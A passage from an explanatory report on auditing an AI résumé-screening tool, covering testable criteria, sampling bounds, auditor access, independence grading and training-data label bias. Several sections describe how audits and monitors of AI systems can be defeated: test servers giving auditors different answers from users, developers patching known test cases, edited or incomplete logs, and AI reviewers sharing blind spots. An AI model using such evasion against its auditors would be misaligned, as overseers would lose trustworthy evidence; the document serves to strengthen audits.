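| Risk assessment (California) | Larger businesses | State agency, on demand | Data; some context | In force; existing uses due by end of 2027 |
| Model-risk guidance (US banks) | Bank | Validators; internal audit checks their process | Performance; development data | Revised in April; not enforceable |

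None of the eight obliges an organisation to let an outsider test the system in operation.

### From an answer to a test

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor judges a system against public criteria drawn from a law or standard, all of which the system must meet. Their criteria for New York City's hiring law cover impact ratios, governance and risk assessment. Under governance, the auditee must have someone accountable for the risk of bias and must show that this person has carried out their duties. The main criteria on risk assessment are easier to satisfy because they require only a completed assessment that identifies the relevant risks and evaluates them appropriately. The auditor can interview the people who wrote the assessment, but a developer might still pass if it describes a risk well but does nothing about it.

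Checking the answers themselves takes six steps.

1. Extract each claim. "Trained recruiters review every decision and can change it" contains three claims, about training, review and authority, and any of them could be false while the others are true.
2. Name its owner. The hospital group can answer for its recruiters, but only the developer may know how it measured the tool's accuracy. If nobody will take responsibility for a claim, the auditor should report that as a finding.
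3. Attach a criterion. It replaces a loose word such as "fair" or "reviews" with something the auditor can check. If the law is stricter than the organisation's promise, the criterion should follow the law.
4. Specify the evidence and the test. The auditor writes down which records to examine, who could have altered them, and what they cover.
5. Set a tolerance. The auditor decides how many failures are acceptable before seeing any results.
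6. Record what the form never asked. An assessment may describe human review without mentioning how many applications each recruiter handles in a day. Each omission that could affect an applicant becomes a new criterion.

For the fourth step, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recommends attaching three facts to every important record: whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. The paper describes a collection of records on 3,413 web addresses in which 82 readings may have been partial. For 74 of these, the recording tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. Even an authentic record of this kind can mislead a reader who takes it for the whole page. Similarly, a genuine export from the screening tool might omit every application that a recruiter deleted.

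The table applies the first five steps to other answers that the hospital group might have given.

| Answer on the form | Owner | Criterion | Evidence and test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only recruitment staff can see applications" | IT manager | No account outside the recruitment team has access | Compare every active account with the current staff list | None |
| "We delete applications after 12 months" | Data protection officer | No copy older than 12 months remains without a recorded legal reason | Search the live database, backups and the developer's copy | None without a reason |
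| "Applicants can challenge a rejection" (planned) | Head of recruitment | A person reconsiders each challenge and replies within 14 days | Submit test challenges and trace all real ones from the past year | 5% late; none unanswered |

The third answer shows why the auditor should copy the status box along with the claim. If the complaints procedure is still only a plan, it doesn't protect the applicant, and the auditor should treat it as absent when judging the remaining risk.

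A long assessment form may contain a hundred claims, and an auditor who tests them all could use up the budget on trivial ones. The auditor should begin with the claims that could change an applicant's outcome if they are false.

### "A human reviews every decision"

As written, this claim is too vague to test. "Reviews" could mean reading the application or glancing down a list of scores. California's rules offer a better definition. They count a human as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. For the screening tool, the auditor might write:

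> Before the hospital group rejects an applicant, a recruiter must open the full application and record a decision with a reason. The recruiter must have completed training on the score and have authority to change the outcome.

The auditor next decides which cases to examine. Suppose the hospital group received 10,000 applications in the past 12 months and rejected 6,000 that scored below 60. The sample should come from those 6,000. Recruiters read the higher-scoring applications, so including them would make the failures look rarer.

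A case fails if it does not meet every part of the criterion. It also fails if its record is missing, because otherwise the hospital group would gain from keeping poor records. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An auditor who needs a full year of cases therefore has to arrange longer storage before the year begins.

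Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the 6,000 cases at random and finds no failures. If a share *p* of all the rejections had no proper review, each sampled case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all 300 pass with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 4.9%, so a sample without failures would be unlikely if recruiters had skipped the review in 1% or more of cases. Setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.99%, the 95% upper confidence bound. For samples without failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, here 3/300 or 1%.

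The auditor can then report, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of these rejections, or roughly 60 people, lacked a review. The sample can't establish that a human reviewed *every* decision. If a recruiter skipped 30 applications, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in five.

The 1% bound doesn't hold for each group of applicants either. If 5% of the rejected applicants have foreign qualifications, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and even if none of those cases shows a failure, the upper bound for that group is 18%. The full 6,000 would include about 300 such applicants, so the auditor should check all of them.

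If the auditor finds one failure, the statement on the form is false, and the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Whether the hospital group fails the audit depends on the tolerance. If the law requires review of every rejection, one failure is enough. If it allows a failure rate of up to 2% and requires the upper bound to stay below that figure, a sample with one failure would pass and one with two would narrowly fail. Even if the hospital group passes, the report should note that the assessment was wrong and the hospital group should correct it.

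If the software logs each time someone opens an application, the auditor can query all 6,000 cases to check whether each application was opened before it was rejected. The auditor then needs a sample only for checks that require a person to read the file, such as whether the recorded reason fits the application. Neither kind of check shows whether the recruiters think for themselves or follow the score, which depends on how they behave when using the system.

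### Weaknesses of starting from a form

Audit criteria based on a completed assessment form leave out any risk the assessor missed. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), reports that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. An assessor who thinks mainly about privacy may never ask how an applicant can explain a gap in her work history caused by illness. The auditor could then confirm that every answer on the form is true and still miss this problem.

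The sixth step helps only if the auditor notices the omission. The minimum criteria set by law should therefore apply whatever the form contains. They should include results for each group of applicants, a way to correct errors, and control over who can change the cut-off. The accountants' assurance standard supports this because it requires criteria to be complete, as well as relevant, reliable, neutral and understandable (Brown, 2026, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*).

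The auditor should also talk to rejected applicants and recruiters before settling the criteria. A recruiter may mention that nobody opens the low-scoring folder in January, or an applicant may say that the website rejected her certificate. Those who agree to talk won't be typical of everyone affected, so the auditor should use their accounts to decide what to test, and use other methods to measure how common the problems are.

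Findings from one part of an audit can also expose gaps in another. Lam and colleagues give the example of a risk assessment showing that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. An auditor calculating impact ratios needs to know this, because members of a group could "pass" the tool at the same rate as others and still appear mainly on page four.

Scored assessments create another problem because the organisation that supplies the answers also benefits from a good score. In Canada, a raw impact score of 56% puts a system at level III. If the department's answers about its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% and the system falls to level II. A human must make the final decision at level III, but at level II the decision can be fully automated. A generous description of lesser safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for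 a human decision, which is one of the strongest safeguards. Publication and peer review make this riskier for the department, and some departments will deserve the deduction. An auditor should recalculate the score from the evidence and give no points for safeguards that are not yet in use.

Organisations may also promise less if auditors test every promise. They could replace "A human reviews every decision" with "human review takes place where appropriate", which auditors could not disprove by checking a sample of decisions. The audit rules should treat an answer that nobody can test as missing.

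The last weakness is that an audit of an organisation's procedures may never examine the system itself. A certification body working under ISO/IEC 42001 could confirm that the hospital group writes an impact assessment every year, has a manager approve it and files it correctly, without opening any applications. Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells audits, reports that the first audits under the Digital Services Act also mostly examined procedures, partly because criteria for how algorithms behave were largely missing.

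Auditing procedures is reasonable when somebody else has tested the system properly. In the American bank guidance, internal auditors generally don't repeat the validators' work and instead judge whether it was rigorous. Most employers have no validators, so an auditor who checks only their procedures may be relying on tests that nobody did. A drafter can close the gap with a clause such as this:

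> The auditor must test each safeguard the deployer relies on to prevent a wrongful rejection, using the system itself or records of individual decisions from the audit period. Policies, training materials and interviews may support a finding but are not enough on their own.

Limiting the clause to wrongful rejections keeps the cost down. The auditor would have to test human review and the complaints procedure directly, but could still accept documents as evidence for a minor promise, such as the date of the next policy review.

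## Getting access and evidence the auditee does not control

To test the screening tool, an auditor needs access to software, records and staff that the developer or the hospital group controls. Either could appear cooperative while sharing only favorable evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York City's rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to a hiring tool. When a law doesn't address access, the auditor has to negotiate for it with the company under audit.

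### What each level of access can show

Auditors can often only send a system inputs and look at its outputs, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little. Grey-box access reveals some of the system's inner workings, and white-box access reveals all of them. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Members of the public usually have less access than any of these, because they see only the decisions that reach them.

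| Access | What the auditor of the screening tool gets | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs only | Rejection letters, job advertisements, published reports | That the employer rejected particular people | The scores, the cut-off and how typical these cases are |
| Queries | Scores for test applications the auditor has written | That the tool misreads a certificate, or scores two nearly identical applications differently | The cause, and faults in applications nobody tried |
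| Internal model and logs | The formula, its weights, and records of past scores and decisions | Which inputs move the score, and what happened to real applicants | The developer's reasons, and events that nobody logged |
| Documents, staff and test environments | Design notes, internal test results, interviews, a working copy of the system | What the developer aimed for and knew, and whether staff follow the written procedures | Anything that staff conceal or never wrote down |

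Queries can prove that a fault exists but not that the system has none, because nobody can try every possible application. An auditor who writes 500 test applications may never include the type of foreign certificate that the tool misreads. Queries also can't show which part of the system caused a fault. If an application scores 57, the auditor can't tell whether the software extracted the wrong qualifications or the model undervalued the right ones. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

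Google told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But much of their evidence for white-box access comes from neural networks, where auditors can use the internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures. If the screening tool is a formula with 20 weights, an auditor can read it directly. The case for documents and interviews applies to simple tools too. The training records would show, for example, that the model learned to predict whom past employers hired rather than who did the job well.

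*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favorable to queries and argues that every auditor should at least be able to run them. Developers can produce very different models from the same training data or the same training method, so only the finished model shows how the system treats applicants. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on tools from several companies. But the paper accepts that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of a "like", which spread angry and misleading posts. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the instructions for ranking posts could have questioned that choice much earlier.

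The auditor will usually need access from two companies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies access by the records an investigator can actually obtain, and its typical grey-box investigator is an organisation using another company's model, as the hospital group is. The hospital group can hand over the scores, the cut-off and the recruiters' decisions, but only the developer has the model's weights and training data. The auditor cannot examine those under a contract with the hospital group alone.

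In practice, access depends on who the auditor is. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and users have black-box access. Regulators' access falls between that of internal teams and third-party auditors. No group sees everything, since outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in an internal team's controlled tests.

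An auditor's access limits how much confidence they can offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that build the most capable AI models. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks querying a system and largely believes what the company says about itself. This can reveal glaring faults but not a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At the next level, which takes months, the auditor interviews staff, repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. This can expose selective reporting of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels are meant to detect most or nearly all deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered them not yet feasible.

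The lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more, by a very loose estimate. An audit of a hiring tool should cost far less, but its auditor also can't promise to detect concealment after two weeks of queries.

### What the largest platforms must hand over

The European Commission's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act are the most detailed model for a drafter. Before the auditor begins any tests, the platform must supply:

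- a description of its internal controls for each legal duty, with its benchmarks and all past and present measurements
- its own analysis of the risks, if it has made one
- an account of who makes decisions, how it stores and processes data, and how the relevant algorithms interact

During the audit, the platform must give the auditor access without undue delay to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its documents, computer systems, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. It must also provide people who can operate and explain the test environments. If a contractor holds the information, the platform must help the auditor get it. Under a similar rule for hiring tools, the hospital group could not refuse a request merely because the developer had the records.

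The platform and the auditor may disagree about what is "necessary", so they must agree in writing on how to request data and settle disputes. The auditor attaches this agreement to the audit report. The auditor chooses samples without interference from the platform, and must run further tests if it has reasonable doubts about what the platform has provided. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why in the report.

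That explanation may embarrass a platform that withheld evidence, but a hiring law could attach a more definite consequence:

> If the developer or deployer withholds anything the auditor requested, the auditor must name the withheld item in the report and may not reach a positive conclusion on any criterion that depends on it.

The developer would then gain nothing by hiding a bad test result. It could still refuse an unreasonable request, but it would have to persuade the auditor that no audit criterion depended on the material requested.

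### Checking that the test system is the real one

A test environment is useful only if it behaves like the system that applicants face. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes query results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, but the later *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists giving auditors and ordinary users different answers as one way a platform can game an audit. The difference may also be accidental, for example if the test server still runs last month's software. The Commission's rules count any error or omission in the test environment as a misstatement, whether or not it is intentional.

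An auditor can check for differences by including queries whose correct answers they already know. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) suggests getting those answers from outside labellers or from the public version of the system. Suppose the auditor plans to send 400 test applications to the developer's test server. With the hospital group's permission but without telling the developer, the auditor first submits 40 of them through the ordinary careers page and gets their scores from the hospital group's records.

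If the test server gives the wrong score for a random 20 of the 400 applications, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them is among the 40 checked. If it gives the wrong score for only two, the chance falls to 19%. The check is much better at finding widespread differences than isolated ones. Since a few altered answers can hide a small gap between groups, the auditor should also examine real decisions from the audit period.

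### Audits without permission

Researchers, journalists and campaigners can test a system without asking its owner. They choose their own questions and can publish unfavourable results without risking the loss of a client. A company that doesn't know about the test can't prepare for it. But these outside testers usually have the least access, and have to infer how the system works from what it does in public.

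Diakopoulos lists two methods researchers use. In a "sock puppet" audit, researchers create artificial users and record how the system treats them. In data donation, real users share what the system has shown them. He considers donated data closer to real experience, although people who volunteer may not be typical of everyone affected.

To test the screening tool, researchers might send pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in whether a nursing certificate is domestic or foreign. They would see invitations and rejections but no scores. If the tool gave the application with the domestic certificate 85 and the other 65, both would pass the cut-off of 60 and the researchers might find no difference. If they did find one, they couldn't tell whether the tool or the recruiter had caused it. Their test would still improve on a laboratory test of the software by measuring the hospital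 group's whole decision. But it would waste some of a recruiter's time, which is a reason to keep such studies small.

Researchers also run legal risks, since websites often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), American academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination asked a federal court whether they could be prosecuted for using false profiles. The judge concluded that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself violate the federal computer crime law. That decision doesn't bind other courts or stop a company from suing for breach of contract. A company can also shut researchers out, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political advertisements from volunteers.

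Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for people who do safety research and audits in good faith. The protection would apply only to those who follow established good practice, so a careless researcher who leaks applicants' records would still be liable. Legislators can also give selected outsiders better access. Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain platform data and study questions that the official auditor never considered.

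### Protecting secrets without hiding faults

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit an auditor's access. The hospital group's applications may contain health information, and a competitor could use the developer's code. Some laws protect these interests. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and the GDPR requires measures such as audits to be necessary and proportionate.

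Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that access to code, logs and infrastructure gives better assurance but increases security risk. They suggest letting only certain auditors see the most sensitive material, in a secure room or for a limited time. Casper and colleagues describe a technical alternative, in which the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real model and data. This keeps the model on the developer's servers, but the auditor needs a way to confirm that the developer used the right model.

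Casper and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive information, and that developers' own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor. They also want a procedure for ruling on a developer's objections to particular requests. Under a hiring law, the regulator could rule on these objections within, say, ten working days. The confidentiality agreement should cover code and personal data but never the existence of a fault. Otherwise, the developer could call a discriminatory weight in the formula a trade secret and keep it out of the report.

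### Grading independence from 0 to 3

An auditor with complete access may still rely on records that the developer has edited, or may check the tool with the same AI model that the developer used to build it and repeat the model's mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading an audit's independence on three axes. Existing conflict-of-interest tests deal mainly with the first, control of the auditor.

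| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor and auditee share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same AI model, tools and hosting | The system itself, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company that keeps the logs |
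| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody without detection once the record is complete, but the company could have invented it beforehand |
| 3 | An outside body, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and the auditor has a separate route to the data | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware that shows which software made the record |

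The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, technology and evidence. Suppose the developer hires an outside firm, so the audit gets 2 for control. The tool uses a commercial language model to read certificates, and the firm checks the readings with the same model and tools on the same hosting service, so the audit gets 0 for technology. It gets 1 for evidence because the firm works from the developer's ordinary logs. The overall grade is 0, and it would still be 0 if a regulator appointed the firm, although the control grade would rise to 3.

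The lowest-grade rule assumes that someone wants an undeserved good result and will exploit the weakest part of the audit. An audit can reach the wrong conclusion because a captured auditor ignores sound evidence or because an honest auditor relies on forged records.

### Why a second opinion may add little

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula to show the effect of shared technology. Let *p*_A be the probability that one reviewer misses a fault and *p*_B the probability that another misses it. The correlation ρ measures how strongly their misses coincide, from 0 for no relationship to 1 when two equally good reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is:

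*p*_A·*p*_B + ρ·√(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)·*p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are unrelated, and the second adds the effect of shared blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If ρ is 0, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.16) = 8%, so both miss 12%, three times as many as when ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

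More reviewers do not solve the problem. With *n* reviewers and the same correlation between every pair, the number of independent opinions they are worth is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two. This figure measures how much information their average provides. Pairwise correlation isn't enough to calculate the chance that all of them miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander give two models that agree on how often any one reviewer misses a fault and how often any two both miss it. With nine reviewers, all nine miss 0.94% of faults in one model and 4.64% in the other.

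A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for AI reviewers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and compared a subset of the ratings with human ones. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so two of the best products may not provide independent opinions. If the same correlation applied to missed faults, both reviewers in the example would miss 14.4% of faults. But a rating error isn't the same as a missed fault, and the human ratings are themselves judgements.

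### Problems with the lowest-grade rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find, using inputs they chose rather than measured in real audits. In their model, an external firm that uses the auditee's own family of AI models finds and reports as little as 8.9% of the faults the auditee missed, depending on the type of fault. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records finds and reports at least 51.6%. The comparison suggests that technology matters more than who employs the auditor, provided that internal teams can report enough of what they find. The model assumes they report 60%. If managers suppressed so many findings that the team reported only 10%, its figure would be 8.6% and its advantage would disappear.

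The rule also treats a 2 for control as equal to a 2 for evidence, although nobody has shown that they provide the same protection. Splitting one level of a scale into two could change an audit's overall grade even if the audit stayed the same. For high-risk systems, the suggested minimum is 2 on every axis, so the internal team above fails with grades of 1, 3 and 3. Yet an audit that passes with exactly 2 on all three can find as few as 45.8% of faults in the model, fewer than the internal team finds.

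Averaging the grades would be worse than taking the lowest. When Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 64 combinations of grades with the model's worst-case results, the average overrated the audit in 92% of them, and the lowest grade did so in 27%. They also concede that multiplying the three grades predicts the results slightly better than taking the lowest. The assumption of an attacker is another weakness, because a careless but honest developer doesn't forge its logs. An independent auditor with good technology may therefore find many of that developer's faults even though the evidence is graded only 1.

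A law should therefore require auditors to publish all three grades with reasons, but should not set a pass mark for the lowest grade until someone has tested the scales on real audits. The proposal is also aimed at AI agents, which act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for a model that only scores applications for a human to decide on. For the screening tool, their scales are most useful when the auditor plans to use AI or when the developer controls all the records.

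### Genuine records with gaps

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the AI Act doesn't require a high-risk system's automatic logs to be protected against later changes. One simple protection is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Editing the file changes the code. If the hospital group sends the regulator a fingerprint of its decision log every night, it can't alter its March records in October without the regulator being able to detect the change.

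A fingerprint can't show that a record was incomplete from the start, so Ghanem and Al-Bander keep coverage separate from their evidence grade. Under their protocol, a record with no stated coverage can support conclusions only about the part somebody observed.

Suppose the screening tool's log contains 10,000 applications, all genuine. The careers website sent 10,400 confirmation emails in the same period. The auditor traces the difference and finds that 150 people withdrew, while the other 250 had attached scanned certificates that the tool couldn't open. It gave these people no score and no recruiter ever saw them, so they appear in no calculation of error rates or impact ratios. The auditor could have examined every line of the log without finding them. An audit requirement should therefore include an outside count:

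The auditor must compare the number of decisions in the deployer's records with a count of applications from a separate source, such as the email provider or a job board. It must also trace any difference and report how many applications remain unexplained.

Even the emails would miss applicants whose forms crashed before they could submit them. To detect these crashes, the auditor could check the website's error logs or try applying with a scanned certificate.

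## Auditing the training data

Once access is settled, the auditor of the screening tool can start with the model's training data. Each of the developer's 40,000 old applications has a label that records whether the employer hired the person. The model learns to predict this label. If past employers treated some applicants unfairly, the model can repeat that unfairness in every score, and its test results may still look excellent.

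### Criteria in Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and accurate as the developer can make them, under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these duties apply to hiring tools and the Act's other listed uses from 2 December 2027. Developers of hiring tools will still assess their own compliance.

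ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. The final draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists 23 characteristics of data, and ISO/IEC published the finished version in November 2024. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to ISO/IEC, defines no detailed methods or metrics, so a developer could manage poor data systematically and still comply. Part 4 gives guidance on labelling. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that European standards on datasets and on bias were still in development in July 2026.

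| Check | Article 10 | Closest headings in ISO/IEC 5259-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and legal basis | Origin of the data and original purpose of collection, 10(2)(b) | Traceability, credibility, compliance |
| Coverage | Representative data, 10(3), suited to the setting, 10(4) | Representativeness, balance, diversity |
| Meaning of the label | Assumptions about what the data measure, 10(2)(d) | Relevance |
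| Errors and missing values | Free of errors and complete as far as possible, 10(3) | Accuracy, completeness, consistency |
| Stand-ins for protected traits | Finding and reducing bias, 10(2)(f) and (g) | None by name |
| Overlap of training and test data | No explicit rule | None by name |
| Changes since collection | Cleaning and updating, 10(2)(c) | Currentness, timeliness |

Article 10 contains no numerical thresholds, so whoever writes the audit criteria has to choose them.

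### Where the data came from

The auditor should ask for a data sheet, which describes how the developer collected the data, from whom and for what purpose, and a lineage record, which traces each item from its source through every later change. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard such documentation as optional and time-consuming, so both may be missing. Verma and colleagues also report that poor labelling and inaccuracies are a particular problem in data from outside vendors.

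The auditor can then draw 100 of the 40,000 applications at random and look for the customer that supplied each one, the contract that allowed the transfer and the privacy notice that the applicant saw. People sent these applications to get a job, and an employer's right to read them doesn't automatically allow a software company to build a product from them. Signs of failure would include contracts that cover only 34,000 of the 40,000 records, or a training file that still contains an application the employer had promised the applicant it would delete after 12 months.

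*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions from the web that developers can use to train AI models. The researchers found résumés among the images and examined 168 that they could link to people with an online presence. Many included a photograph, a date and place of birth, or a passport or driving licence number. These 168 are only the résumés that the researchers validated, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many the collection contains.

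### Whom the data cover

The auditor next compares the people in the training data with the people who now apply. To do this, the auditor needs a breakdown of both by job, place and group, and a list of the records that the developer discarded, with its reasons. If one in 20 of the hospital group's applicants has a foreign qualification but only 60 of the 40,000 training records include one, that would be a sign of failure. So would a rule that dropped every application with a scanned certificate.

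Biased labels may do more harm than poor coverage, though coverage gets a lot of attention in law and research. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged seven well-known datasets and trained models on the results. They measured how much more often a model recognised deserving people in one group than in another. In a dataset on income, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points before any damage. It rose to 21 points when the researchers removed every woman from the training data, and also when they kept the women but relabelled a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group hardly widened the gap.

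These faults were artificial, and the researchers assumed the original labels were correct. Having only 60 foreign qualifications in the data can still cause harm, since software can hardly learn to process certificates that almost never appear in its training data. But the results are evidence against the usual remedy of adding more records from the missing group. If those records carry biased labels, the model may treat the group worse than before.

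### What the label measures

The screening tool's label records whom past employers hired, but the hospital group wants to know who would be a good ward clerk. A simplified example shows how much harm this difference can cause. Two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. Past managers rated as good 90% of the qualified applicants in group A, 70% of those in group B, and none of the unqualified applicants in either group. The developer uses these ratings as labels for a model that reproduces them perfectly.

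| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants the managers rated as good, whom the model selects | 450 | 350 |
| Qualified applicants the model rejects | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy measured against the managers' ratings | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy measured against true qualification | 95% | 85% |

The model selects 45% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.78. A performance test that treats the managers' ratings as correct finds no errors in either group, however many applications it includes. A better model that selected all 1,000 qualified people would score only 90%, because its selections would differ from the managers' ratings for 200 of the 2,000 applicants.

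The impact ratio might raise suspicion, because it doesn't depend on the labels. But the developer could reply that group B had fewer good applicants, and cite the model's perfect accuracy as proof. The ratio can also hide the fault. If 640 people in group B were qualified, the managers would rate 448 of them as good and the ratio would be almost 1.00. The model would still reject 192 qualified people in group B, compared with 50 in group A.

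Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found racial bias in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software gave them lower scores.

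Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection in which equally sick patients had the same chance of a place, and the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

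The cost figures recorded costs accurately. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would have passed a conventional check of whether cost was a reliable, well-measured quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which measured illness separately from spending.

An auditor of the screening tool can get a separate measure by having independent raters relabel a sample of the old applications. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a similar method to check labels that AI had attached to LinkedIn job postings. Its sample includes both postings the AI was likely to flag and postings it was unlikely to flag. The study masks pay amounts, because a reader who sees a high salary might be more inclined to call the job remote, but leaves the surrounding sentences, which may contain evidence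 the reader needs. A sample of 350 postings was enough to reach a conclusion about one AI model's labels.

For the screening tool, the raters should be experienced recruiters with no tie to the developer. They need a written definition of "qualified" and must not see the old label or the tool's score. The auditor should mask names and other signs of group membership but leave the work history intact. In the example, the managers' only mistakes were turning down qualified people. If the auditor drew 200 rejected people from each group, the raters would on average find about 18 qualified people in group A and 46 in group B. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance, and the auditor should treat it as a sign of failure. A real auditor, who doesn't know where the mistakes are, should also have the raters reassess some of the people whom managers approved.

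The new raters may share the earlier managers' prejudices, and masking only partly reduces this risk. Job performance would be better evidence, but employers have it only for the people they hired.

Automated checks are cheaper but can miss the problem. Ceccon and colleagues propose comparing how well a model separates positive from negative labels in each group, since random labeling errors make the two harder to separate. Other methods flag records where a model confidently predicts a different label from the one recorded. In the example, the model separates the labels perfectly in both groups and always predicts the recorded label, so both approaches would find nothing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which adapts the second approach to images, states that its estimates remain proxies unless someone verifies the labels independently.

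### Errors and missing values

The auditor looks for errors by drawing a fresh random sample of training records and comparing each one with the original application. The sample should come from the customers' archives rather than the developer's file, because the developer's file will not contain records that were lost during processing.

Auditors should count missing values separately for each group, because a rate several times higher in one group than in another is a sign of failure even when the overall rate is low. Suppose the qualifications field is blank in 4% of the 38,000 records of people with domestic qualifications and in 35% of the 2,000 records of people with foreign ones. The overall rate is only 5.6%, but if the model treats a blank as "no qualifications", it has learned from 700 people with foreign qualifications as though they had none.

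Article 10 requires training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so a few mistakes don't breach it. The developer should still have to show what it did to find and correct them.

### Fields that stand in for protected traits

Developers often delete sex and ethnicity from training data and describe the result as neutral. Other fields can still reveal such traits. A graduation year suggests an applicant's age, and membership of a women's hockey club suggests her sex.

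To measure how well the remaining fields reveal a protected trait, the auditor trains a second model to predict the trait from them. A common measure of that model's success runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of the groups. In Ceccon and colleagues' income data, the figure for sex was 0.93. Biased labels generally did the most damage in the datasets where the remaining fields best predicted the protected trait. This makes sense because a model can copy a prejudice against a group only if its inputs contain some sign of who belongs to it.

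A high figure is a reason to look further, not a failure in itself, since some of the fields may matter for the job. A field signals failure if it reveals the group, affects the score and has no bearing on a ward clerk's work. The developer may object that removing it makes the model less accurate, but this objection carries little weight if the labels are biased, because the developer measures accuracy against those same labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing selected fields improved predictions of the true outcome.

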